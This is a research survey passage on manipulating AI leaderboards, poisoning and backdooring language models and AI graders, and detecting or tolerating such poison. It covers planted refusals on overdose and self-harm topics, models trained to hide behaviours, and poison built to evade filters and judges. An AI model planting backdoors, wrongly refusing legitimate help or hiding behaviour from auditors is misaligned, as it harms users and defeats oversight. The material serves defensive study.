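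Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three votes in the same collection also changed the leader. They then set a stricter test, which required a new order in which the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Passing this test took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets, and in some cases they could not pass it within their limit of 5% of the votes.

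The numbers are small mostly because the top two models were nearly tied. The searches also picked the most influential votes from the full record, which a voter can't do in advance. Arena's rankings can still separate strong models from weak ones, but ranking first is poor evidence that a model is better than the runner-up. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games similarly changed the top team in a basketball ranking made with the same formula.

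Better questions and judges seem to make rankings more stable. MT-bench has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, and Huang, Shen and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human judgements (2.74%) to change the top-ranked model. Replacing people with AI judges did not make rankings consistently more or less stable. In a set of Arena battles judged by a language model, removing nine of 49,938 judgements changed the top-ranked model.

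### Moving a model without false votes

Honest votes can also be used to manipulate a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three strategies on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. One was strategic voting, the kind of false voting described above, which raised some models by up to 20 places when the false votes amounted to about 10% of the original total.

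In strategic prompting, the attacker asks questions that suit a particular model and then votes honestly. Adding up to 10,000 battles in one language raised models by up to 15 places, as when one model rose from 33rd to 18th with extra questions in Hungarian. Some models moved with as few as 500 extra battles. Arena could look for a sudden rush of questions in Hungarian, but choosing questions by the skills they required, such as creativity or mathematics, worked almost as well and would be harder to notice.

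This strategy can also corrupt later tests. If a developer reuses the arena's questions to evaluate new models, the test will contain too many questions that suited one model, and so will favour similar models.

In strategic nomination, the attacker submits extra models to the arena and needs no dishonest voters. When every pair has met equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks models by their average win rate. In the honest version of the example, A's average is 62.5% and B's is 63%. If the attacker adds a model D that loses to A 80% of the time and to B 70% of the time, A's average rises to 68.3% and B's to 65.3%, so A takes first place. In the experiments, one model rose from 19th to fourth with 10 added copies of the competitor that helped it most, although most gains were between one and seven places.

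Fleisig and colleagues raised one model by 45 places by combining nomination with prompting, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than 10 places under this attack. The number of manipulations needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so it would take about 500,000 extra battles there to match the effect of 10,000 in the experiment. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much closer in size to the one in the experiment.

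### Arena's defences and its reply to critics

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's operators on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could use it, a system for detecting malicious users and a filter for votes on answers that revealed a model's name. The operators were adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

These measures don't make an attack impossible, but they make it more expensive. The paper gives the cost as

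$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number allowed per account, and each *c* is the price of an account, an action or the classifier. If an account could ask 100 questions, an attacker who needed 45,000 would have to obtain 450 accounts. Ignoring votes on repeated questions could cost an attacker even more, because it would force them to prepare a new question and classifier each time. At the paper's estimate of $2.20 per question, the attack would cost about $99,000 instead of $440.

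Detecting suspicious voting patterns is a less reliable defence. When neither model in a pair mattered to the attackers, a statistical test caught those who voted at random but not those who followed the public ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing ranking too strongly, but their attack still raised its target model by six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer.

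None of this addresses strategic prompting or nomination, and Fleisig and colleagues knew of no protection against either on current leaderboards. Against nomination, they tested a version of the formula that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

Arena's best-known dispute with its critics was about companies that test models privately before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised unequal access to Arena's data and reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company that tests many variants can release the one with the highest score, but that score may be partly luck. If 27 equally good variants each have a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10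 points too high.

Arena replied that the effect was small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would disappear as new votes came in after release. It said that any company could test multiple variants and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised to mark the scores of heavily tested models as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes. Under its current rules, Arena marks any model tested before release as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". Arena has also published its ranking code so outsiders can check its calculations.

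Arena's answer about random error is convincing, but a company can also train a model to win votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned to appeal to human voters, which ranked second. The public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. More votes would not have corrected the score, because people preferred the experimental model's answers. Arena now requires companies that publish a score before release to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one tested.

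### Test sets that return as training data

A benchmark's author can make a model look better or worse by writing wrong reference answers or leaving out awkward questions, but the effect on the score is limited. If five of XSTest's 250 safe prompts were corrupt, a model's refusal rate on that part of the test would change by at most 2 percentage points. The author has far more influence if developers train on the benchmark, because the corrupt data can then change the model itself.

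Wu and colleagues, whose DPO experiment appeared in the previous section, call this kind of attack BenchDoor. The poisoned data has to plant a backdoor and also raise the model's benchmark score. In symbols, with *M* as the model before or after fine-tuning and *B* as the benchmark, the attack needs a high success rate on triggered inputs and

$$\Delta_{\text{bench}} = \text{Score}(M_{\text{fine-tuned}}, B) - \text{Score}(M_{\text{base}}, B) > 0$$

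The improvement gives developers a reason to use the data. An ordinary backdoor attack only tries to avoid lowering the score.

The paper describes five scenarios, which differ in what the attacker controls and how the developer uses it. Wu and colleagues tested each scenario on three tasks and two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, poisoning 2% to 10% of the data depending on the task. The benchmark score rose by 2 to 53 points across all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs.

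One task was FalseReject, a benchmark that measures how often a model refuses harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The table lists results for Qwen first and Gemma second.

| What the attacker poisons | What the developer does | Rise in FalseReject score, in points | Wrongful refusals on the chosen topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Trains on it and uses a clean test | 37.3 / 36.4 | 91.7% / 99.7% |
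| Test set | Trains on the test questions | 22.1 / 19.4 | 87.3% / 99.7% |
| Test set | Trains on rewritten test questions | 20.2 / 19.2 | 94.3% / 100% |
| Test set | Rewrites the questions and discards close copies | 20.5 / 17.5 | 90.3% / 100% |
| Both | Trains on one and tests on the other | 29.9 / 14.8 | 82.3% / 96.7% |

The chosen topics were preventing and recovering from self-harm, and reducing the harm from drug use and overdoses. The poisoned examples paired legitimate requests for help on these topics with refusals, while the clean examples gave helpful answers to other sensitive but harmless requests. A developer who wanted a less restrictive assistant would have seen the score go up and concluded that the data worked, even though the assistant would probably have refused to help someone asking what to do for a friend who had overdosed.

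Qwen's score rose from 53.0 to 90.3 in the clean-test scenario, partly because the test contained no questions on the poisoned topics. When the benchmark included such questions, wrongful refusals lowered the score, but the clean examples raised it by more. The attacker therefore has to supply mostly good data. That makes BenchDoor a realistic worry for safety training, where developers often reuse published datasets. However, Wu and colleagues did not test whether a higher score would persuade anyone to adopt a dataset.

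The poison for this task was also more concentrated than the 2% rate suggests. Of the 13,300 training examples, 266 were poisoned, but 12,000 were for general instruction-following. About a fifth of the 1,300 examples about sensitive requests were poisoned, so a reviewer who sorted the training data by topic would have had a good chance of noticing the poison.

In the last scenario, the attacker plants the backdoor in the training set and adds the same harmless-looking cue to both that set and the test set. The model learns to use the cue, which raises its score on the attacker's test. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores rose from about 60% to over 99%. Training directly on the test questions had a similar effect. Most developers would suspect a score above 99%, but the FalseReject scores of 77 to 90 are much easier to believe.

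### What rewriting removes

Developers sometimes have a model rewrite test questions to produce more training data, then discard any rewrites that resemble the originals too closely. This filtering, called decontamination, is meant to keep a test's questions out of the training data, but it did not stop the attack. The backdoor worked at least 90.3% of the time in every scenario with rewritten questions, both before and after decontamination.

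Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages usually removed a jailbreak trigger, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the type of trigger. Wu and colleagues had three commercial models rewrite the poisoned questions. The rewriting removed all the rare strings of characters and almost all the invisible characters. But when the trigger was a topic, it survived in more than 99.5% of the questions, and a trigger in the format of the answer options always survived.

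The experiment doesn't show how many poisoned examples decontamination would remove in practice, because Wu and colleagues replaced the discarded examples with new ones to keep the training set's size and poison rate constant. They also ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Two common filters did poorly as well. One flags improbable text. When set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the poison in the other tasks. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. The other filter flags examples that are hard for a model to learn, but after two passes through the poisoned data, the poison was easier for the model than the clean examples.

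A poisoned benchmark may harm a developer who never trains a model on it. Wu and colleagues cite work by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on coding agents that revise their own instructions and tools to improve a benchmark score. A poisoned benchmark led these agents to write insecure code, even though the underlying models did not change.

### Corrupted graders

A corrupted AI grader can falsify the results of every safety test that uses it, including tests with perfectly good questions.

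Graders are vulnerable because they learn from labelled examples too. In *BadJudge* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data of AI judges. The attacker also controlled one of the models being evaluated and made it put a trigger in its answers. Poisoning 1% of the judge's data with a one-token trigger tripled that model's score. In another experiment, a classifier meant to detect toxic prompts let 89% of them through when 10% of the data was poisoned.

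An error rate like that would make a safety report greatly understate how often a model gives harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of test prompts, and the grader misses 89% of those answers. If the grader makes no other mistakes, the reported rate is 0.20 × 0.11, or 2.2%.

The attacker in *BadJudge* has to get the trigger into the answers, which is easy for a company that makes the model but hard for anyone else. A topic is a more practical trigger because it appears in the answers anyway. BenchDoor's sentiment experiment suggests that this could work. Wu and colleagues trained a language model to label social media posts as positive, neutral or negative, a task similar to labelling answers as safe or unsafe. When they poisoned 100 of the 10,000 training examples, Qwen labelled at least 99% of positive and neutral posts about AI as negative. A safety classifier with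 the same kind of fault might approve almost any answer on one topic and behave normally on the rest.

The damage could extend to training, because developers such as NVIDIA use the same kind of classifier to clean their data. If the classifier failed to flag harmful answers on some topic, those answers could stay in the training data. A developer who then used the same classifier to test the finished model would miss the problem again. A second grader helps only if it doesn't have the same fault, and graders trained on the same public dataset might share it.

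Scores can also depend heavily on the grader when nobody has tampered with it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in October 2026 the site replaced its simple rules for identifying commands that AI agents had got wrong with an AI judge. It changed the scoring formula at the same time, and many models moved in the ranking. Arena announced and explained the change, but a corrupted grader could cause a similar shift without any announcement.

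### How far this applies to safety evaluations

Most of the results about votes don't apply directly to safety testing. Developers usually run their safety evaluations privately, with questions that they or their contractors choose, so a stranger can't add votes. Leaderboards are also unusually sensitive to a few corrupt votes, because tiny differences in score can change the ranking. A safety test normally reports a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and a few corrupt results matter only if that rate is close to the limit the developer has set.

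Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, is a partial exception. It uses real user sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Users choose the tasks, so strategic prompting might work on this index, although nobody has published a test of that.

BenchDoor is more relevant to safety evaluations, and keeping a test private only partly protects against it. A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, so a private test rules out the three scenarios with a poisoned test set. But when the attacker poisons only the training data, the backdoor works just as well with a private test. The score still rises, and the test reveals the backdoor only if it covers the poisoned topic.

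A company can keep its test questions secret and still score the answers with a public classifier that another organisation trained on crowdsourced labels. Those labels are probably the easiest way for outside contributors to influence a private evaluation.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI, a research group, corrected FrontierMath, its largely hidden mathematics test, after an internal review found unintentional errors in some of the problems. It would be much harder to catch a contractor who finds a way to make a model comply with harmful requests and doesn't report it, because the test records would contain nothing false.

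## Finding poisoned examples and poisoned models

A developer can search the data for poison before training, or test the trained model for signs of poisoning. Searching the data usually takes fewer resources and can prevent the damage. A detection result means little unless you know what the defender was told about the attack in advance. The detector LightShed, for example, learned from the attacker's own software.

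### Filters that read the text

The cheapest filters score each record by its text alone. A quality classifier rates how well written or useful a text is, and a perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable. Both need only one pass of a model over each record, so developers can afford to run them on a whole corpus. For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

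where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The formula averages over tokens, so one strange word has little effect on a long text. Suppose a prompt has a perplexity of 10, and an attacker adds a trigger token that the model considers a one-in-a-million choice. If the other tokens' probabilities don't change, perplexity rises to about 28 in a 10-token prompt but only to about 11 in a 100-token prompt.

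These filters work on poison that nobody tried to hide. *Winter Soldier* (2025) crafted pretraining poison without trying to make it look natural, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. Fluent poison is harder to filter out. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the attacker is a vendor who supplies biased instruction data. The biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for honest ones, so a filter that removed the text with the highest perplexity would tend to discard honest answers first.

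How well scanners for strange text work also depends on the type of trigger. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of backdoors in image generation, tested a gibberish detector on prompts that contained triggers. The detector caught 70% of the prompts when the trigger was a look-alike character, but only 4–6% when it was an inserted word.

Near-duplicate search looks for repetition. It breaks each record into short overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, then finds records that share many n-grams, or individual n-grams that are unexpectedly common. The search takes little compute, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. *AdvBDGen*, by Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, found that a fixed trigger sentence could pass a perplexity check, but counting n-grams exposed it because it kept appearing.

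They then built a trigger that avoids both checks. A language model paraphrases each prompt differently, in a way that a strong model can learn to recognise and a weak one can't. With 3% of the preference data poisoned, these paraphrases worked about as well as a fixed trigger. Near-duplicate search has another drawback for safety data, because honest refusals often use the same few phrases.

### Reversed labels contain no bad text

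Harmful text belongs in safety data, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers adds no new words. A content filter that ignores which answer is marked as chosen therefore gives the record the same score before and after the swap.

A developer could instead score both answers in each pair with a trusted reward model and flag every pair where the label favors the lower-scoring answer. But even Rando and Tramèr's clean model gave the lower score to the preferred answer in about 27% of honestly labeled pairs. If the labels were reversed on 212 randomly chosen pairs out of the roughly 42,500 in that dataset, this check would flag about 155 of them along with about 11,400 honest pairs, so only about one flagged pair in 75 would be poisoned.

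### Outliers inside the model

Poisoned records that look normal to a reader may still look unusual to a model. The spectral signatures method takes the list of numbers *h* that represents each record in the model's last layer, and finds the direction *v* along which these lists vary most. Each record's score is

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h})^{\top} v\big)^2$$

where *h̄* is the average over all the records. The developer removes the highest-scoring ones. Activation clustering sorts the same lists into groups and treats a group that stands apart as suspicious. Both methods were developed for image classifiers, where a trigger decides the label almost by itself and the last layers amplify it. The calculation is cheap, but if the representations come from a model trained on the suspect data, the developer has to pay for that training first.

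The approach transferred badly to preference data. In the conference version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found no useful separation between clean and poisoned records, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked. They also clustered the records' gradients, but the only mostly poisoned clusters contained between one and five records each.

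Loss was not a reliable signal either. Removing the 10% of records with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen which records to poison at random, by their gradients or by how strongly a clean model favoured the honest answer. Removing the records with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison in the last case but failed in the other two.

Even removing 60% of the poisoned records would probably not have been enough. If 5% of the dataset were poisoned, about 2% would remain, and in the same study, 1% of this selected poison had about 70% as much effect on a Mistral model as 4% did. A filter that uses a model trained on a small trusted dataset might work better. The attacker reverses the labels that a clean model would be most confident about, so the trusted model might disagree strongly with many of them. The study's loss filter used a model that was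 trained on the poisoned data and had already learned to fit the reversed labels.

Filtering out high-loss examples also works poorly against planted refusals. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned records, slightly less than the 50% expected from discarding half at random. Refusing is easier to learn than writing a full answer, so the poisoned records don't have unusually high loss.

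A more ordinary screening test produced similar results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 honest ones from a mathematics dataset, then tried to find them with anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none. The best, an anomaly detector applied to the answers, had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned. If the filter flagged about 100 examples, it caught roughly 38 of the 100 poisoned ones.

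The researchers had also set the filters to flag 2% of examples because they knew the true poison rate, which a real developer wouldn't know. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for image-text data, tries to avoid this problem. It ranks examples on several features, looks for those that consistently rank near the top, and adjusts the number it removes for each dataset.

### Review by a language model

A language model can screen every record for anything suspicious. This requires at least one model call per record, which is affordable for a safety dataset of 12,000 prompts but expensive for a web corpus.

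Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, designed poison to survive this kind of review. They adapted the subliminal learning experiments described earlier. They instructed a teacher model to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to write short answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction examples. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. A judge model read each remaining answer three times, and they deleted the answer if the judge detected favourable sentiment in any reading.

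The resulting dataset looks like data for teaching a model to be concise, but models trained on it became much more likely to name the target when asked for their favourite country or politician. The effect also transferred between model families, which rarely happens with ordinary subliminal learning.

The filters in the study worked well against some attacks. A word-frequency filter and a judge model each caught every poisoned example in a dataset with a conventional trigger word, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6% respectively. A judge given a description of the attack also caught every poisoned example in several subtler datasets. But no filter or judge caught more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples, even when the judge had a full explanation of the method and the target. The same filters flagged 4–8% of clean data.

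Rewriting the data helped more than filtering it. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on each version of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Filtered by a fully informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
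| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing at least halved the effect for three of the four targets in this model, so Draganov and colleagues are too dismissive of it when they call the reductions marginal. But it did less for the larger GPT-4.1, and it still didn't make the data safe to use.

The study also tested four outlier-detection methods, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, and the bias remained after all four. These methods were unlikely to work because every example in the main datasets came from the biased teacher, leaving no clean majority for comparison. The judge and the paraphraser don't need such a majority, but both failed on these datasets and on a version with a trigger, in which half the examples were clean.

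Phantom Transfer is a realistic attack for someone who publishes a whole dataset, but much less realistic for one annotator among many. Its success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could notice anything odd about the data.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

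Influence functions start from something the model gets wrong and estimate which training examples are responsible. For a training example *z* and a test case *z′*, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Each ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, and *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving *z* more weight in training would make the model do worse on *z′*. The method needs a gradient for every training example, and *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate the calculation for any large model.

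Influence scores can find flipped labels well in simple data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one threshold in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. The scores separated flipped from correct labels less clearly on chest X-rays.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness. The researchers flipped labels to imitate annotators who favour long answers or flattery, and influence scores detected these labels better than every other method they tried. But they had to build a separate set of unbiased test cases for each bias, so they already knew which bias they were looking for.

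Influence functions are hard to use against a backdoor, mainly because a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no test case in which the model misbehaves, and so has nothing to trace. They are better suited to investigating a failure that somebody has already found, provided the developer kept the training data.

Some related methods need less information. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary classifier and looks for individual words that affect its decisions unusually strongly. This adds 19–32% to the time for one fine-tuning run. The method is designed for models that assign labels, so a trigger can show up as a word that pushes many examples towards one label. *SAFER* (2025) analyses preference data with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find labels that strongly affect a reward model's safety scores.

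### How many alarms are real?

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of 100,000 preference pairs are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean pairs. It misses about 12 poisoned pairs and flags about 1,235 pairs in total, of which about 238 are poisoned, so roughly four out of five alarms are false.

This is still very useful because it reduces the number of pairs to read from 100,000 to 1,235, which would take about 41 hours at two minutes per pair. The developer could also discard all the flagged pairs and lose only 1% of the clean data, although the loss would matter more if most of it came from one sensitive topic.

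The number of alarms is weak evidence of whether anybody has attacked the dataset. The same detector would flag 1,000 pairs even if the dataset were clean. A developer who expected it to flag 1% of pairs and saw it flag 1.2% might reasonably conclude that its false-alarm rate was slightly higher than they had thought.

Whether 12 missed examples matter depends on the attack. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to SFT backdoors in Llama gives a rough estimate. With 12 poisoned examples among 100,000, the estimated attack success rate is about 13%. If the detector caught 90% of the poison instead of 95%, it would miss 25 examples and the success rate would be about 66%. The formula may not hold for preference pairs or other models, but it shows how much a small difference in the detection rate can matter.

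The 95% figure is also optimistic. A filter that caught 38% of the 250 poisoned pairs, about the best result in the crowdsourcing test, would leave 155 of them.

### Searching a trained model for its trigger

If poisoned examples get through the filters, a developer can still examine the finished model. Examining the model is the only option for someone who downloads it without its training data.

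Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of text memorised during training, which in backdoored models tend to come from the poisoned examples. It then tests recurring fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and can make the output much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

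According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only through a company's service.

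The method doesn't find poison that has no trigger phrase. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran it on 18 models that insert a chosen name or sentence whenever they do a particular task. It flagged none of them, and their scores were no higher than those of clean models. It did extract fragments of the planted content from all 18, so a person reading its output might have noticed something wrong.

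Another approach is to read the trigger directly from the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model with the base model it came from and measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary. Most of that response has nothing to do with poison, since the token rankings for two clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore expresses each token's score as

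$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in a few clean fine-tuned models. The highest-scoring word was part of the true trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the suspect model at all.

An attacker who added a penalty for high scores to the training process defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. Someone who contributes only data can't change the training process, so for attacks by contributors the more important limitation is that the 14 backdoors were in models with only about 350 million parameters.

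The US intelligence community's research agency spent several years on this problem. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that analyzing a model's weights is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for inputs that activate a backdoor was more successful but needed far more computation. They consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses from data that nobody has poisoned, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

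### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. To build one, a researcher records the model's activity on pairs of contrasting texts and uses the difference in activity as the direction to detect. Running the probe adds very little computation to running the model.

Probes have worked extremely well on models built in the style of *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Some of these probes used generic contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger.

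This does not help a developer find the trigger before release, because the probe has nothing to detect until a prompt contains it, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use. It is unclear whether the result holds for backdoors planted with only a few dozen examples.

Other work on models' internal activity assumes more prior knowledge or finds less. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but its researchers already knew the triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched a public sleeper-agent model for hidden behaviour. The search's top suggestions closely resembled the trigger, but none activated the backdoor.

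### Audits for hidden behaviour

An audit looks for the bad behaviour itself, with or without a trigger. Sun and colleagues' own method does this in two stages, using only the outputs of the suspect model and its base model. The first stage compares the two models' next-token predictions on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks where they differ most. The second samples 90 answers per model for each of these tasks and flags any word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers but never in the base model's.

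The auditor doesn't know which task the attacker chose or what the attacker planted. The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, including 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Generating one model's 90 answers for a task took a little over two minutes on a high-end graphics card.

The second stage needs the shortlist. When the researchers ran it on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also introduces new words. The method also depends on the attacker's task being on the list. When the researchers removed that task, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker could avoid detection by rotating among five names for the same thing.

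Sun and colleagues did not test refusals. A stock refusal phrase that appears whenever users ask about one medical topic is the kind of repetition the second stage looks for, but the developer would need a list of sensitive topics instead of tasks.

AI agents can also carry out more open-ended audits. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made 10 guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

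That tool worked mainly on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, where its success rate was over 80%. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, which are closer to poisoned SFT data. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best questioning tools.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do better.

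In audits of the Phantom Transfer models, asking a model directly about its preferences made a judge suspicious in 100% of tests on models with the plain bias, but it also raised false alarms in 30% of tests on a clean model. The same questions worked much less well when the bias depended on a trigger.

### What each method has caught

| Method | Has caught | Has missed | What the defender knew |
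| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality and perplexity filters | Unnatural pretraining poison, rare-word triggers | Fluent biased answers, sentence triggers | Nothing specific |
| N-gram and word-frequency search | Fixed triggers | Paraphrased triggers, Phantom Transfer | Nothing specific in the basic versions |
| Outlier and loss filters | About 60% of one kind of selected DPO poison | Most other DPO poison, planted refusals | The poison rate in the crowdsourcing test |
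| Language-model review | Conventional triggers, some subtler datasets | Phantom Transfer | From nothing to a full description of the attack |
| Influence functions | Flipped image labels, labels favouring length or flattery | No reported test on secret triggers | The bias to look for |
| Microsoft's scanner | Most fixed-output backdoors | Poison tied to a task | Neither the trigger nor the behaviour |
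| Comparing weights | Ordinary backdoors in very small models | Backdoors trained to evade it | The base model, but not the trigger |
| Probes | Prompts that activate sleeper-agent backdoors | Backdoors whose trigger is absent from the prompt | The trigger in some tests, only generic examples in others |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | Words or phrases repeated on one task | Tasks outside its list, content with several names | A list of possible tasks |
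| Investigator agents | Some hidden behaviours, especially those learned from documents | Many behaviours learned from example conversations | That something was planted |

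## Training methods that tolerate corrupted data

Since no filter catches all poisoned data, some researchers assume that part of it will reach training and try to limit the harm it does. They adjust the loss to allow for false labels, train several models and combine their outputs by vote, or replace human labels with automatic checks.

### Correcting for random label errors

DPO's ordinary loss for one preference record is *L*(*w*, *l*) = −ln σ(*βh*). Here *w* is the answer marked as better and *l* the one marked as worse. The quantity *h* measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of *w* than that of *l*, and *β* is a constant. If somebody reverses the label, training minimises *L*(*l*, *w*) instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary loss with

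$$\hat{L}(w,l) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

where *e* is the probability that a label is reversed, which must be below one half. At *e* = 10%, the new loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label.

To see why this works, suppose answer *a* is really better than answer *b*. The label is right with probability 1 − *e* and reversed with probability *e*, so the average of the numerator is

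$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)L(a,b) - eL(b,a)\big] + e\big[(1-e)L(b,a) - eL(a,b)\big] = (1-2e)\,L(a,b)$$

The *L*(*b*, *a*) terms cancel. Dividing by 1 − 2*e* leaves *L*(*a*, *b*), the loss that a correct label would have given.

The correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as much data, which is about 1.6 times as much at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model that wrote positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels reversed at random. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after the corrected version, matching the score from training on clean labels. A similar correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. The theory assumes that developers know *e*, but in practice they have to try several values and see which works best.

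### Why the correction fails against an attacker

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) lists malicious falsification alongside inattention and personal bias as causes of corrupted labels. The cause matters for this loss because its terms cancel only if every label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also point out this condition in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. An attacker violates the condition by concentrating false labels on one trigger or topic.

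The corrected loss can then make things worse. Suppose a share *q* of the labels on one topic is reversed. Ordinary training gives the honest answer a lead of ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), as the section on preference labels explained. With the corrected loss, the lead becomes

$$g = \ln\frac{1-q-e}{q-e}$$

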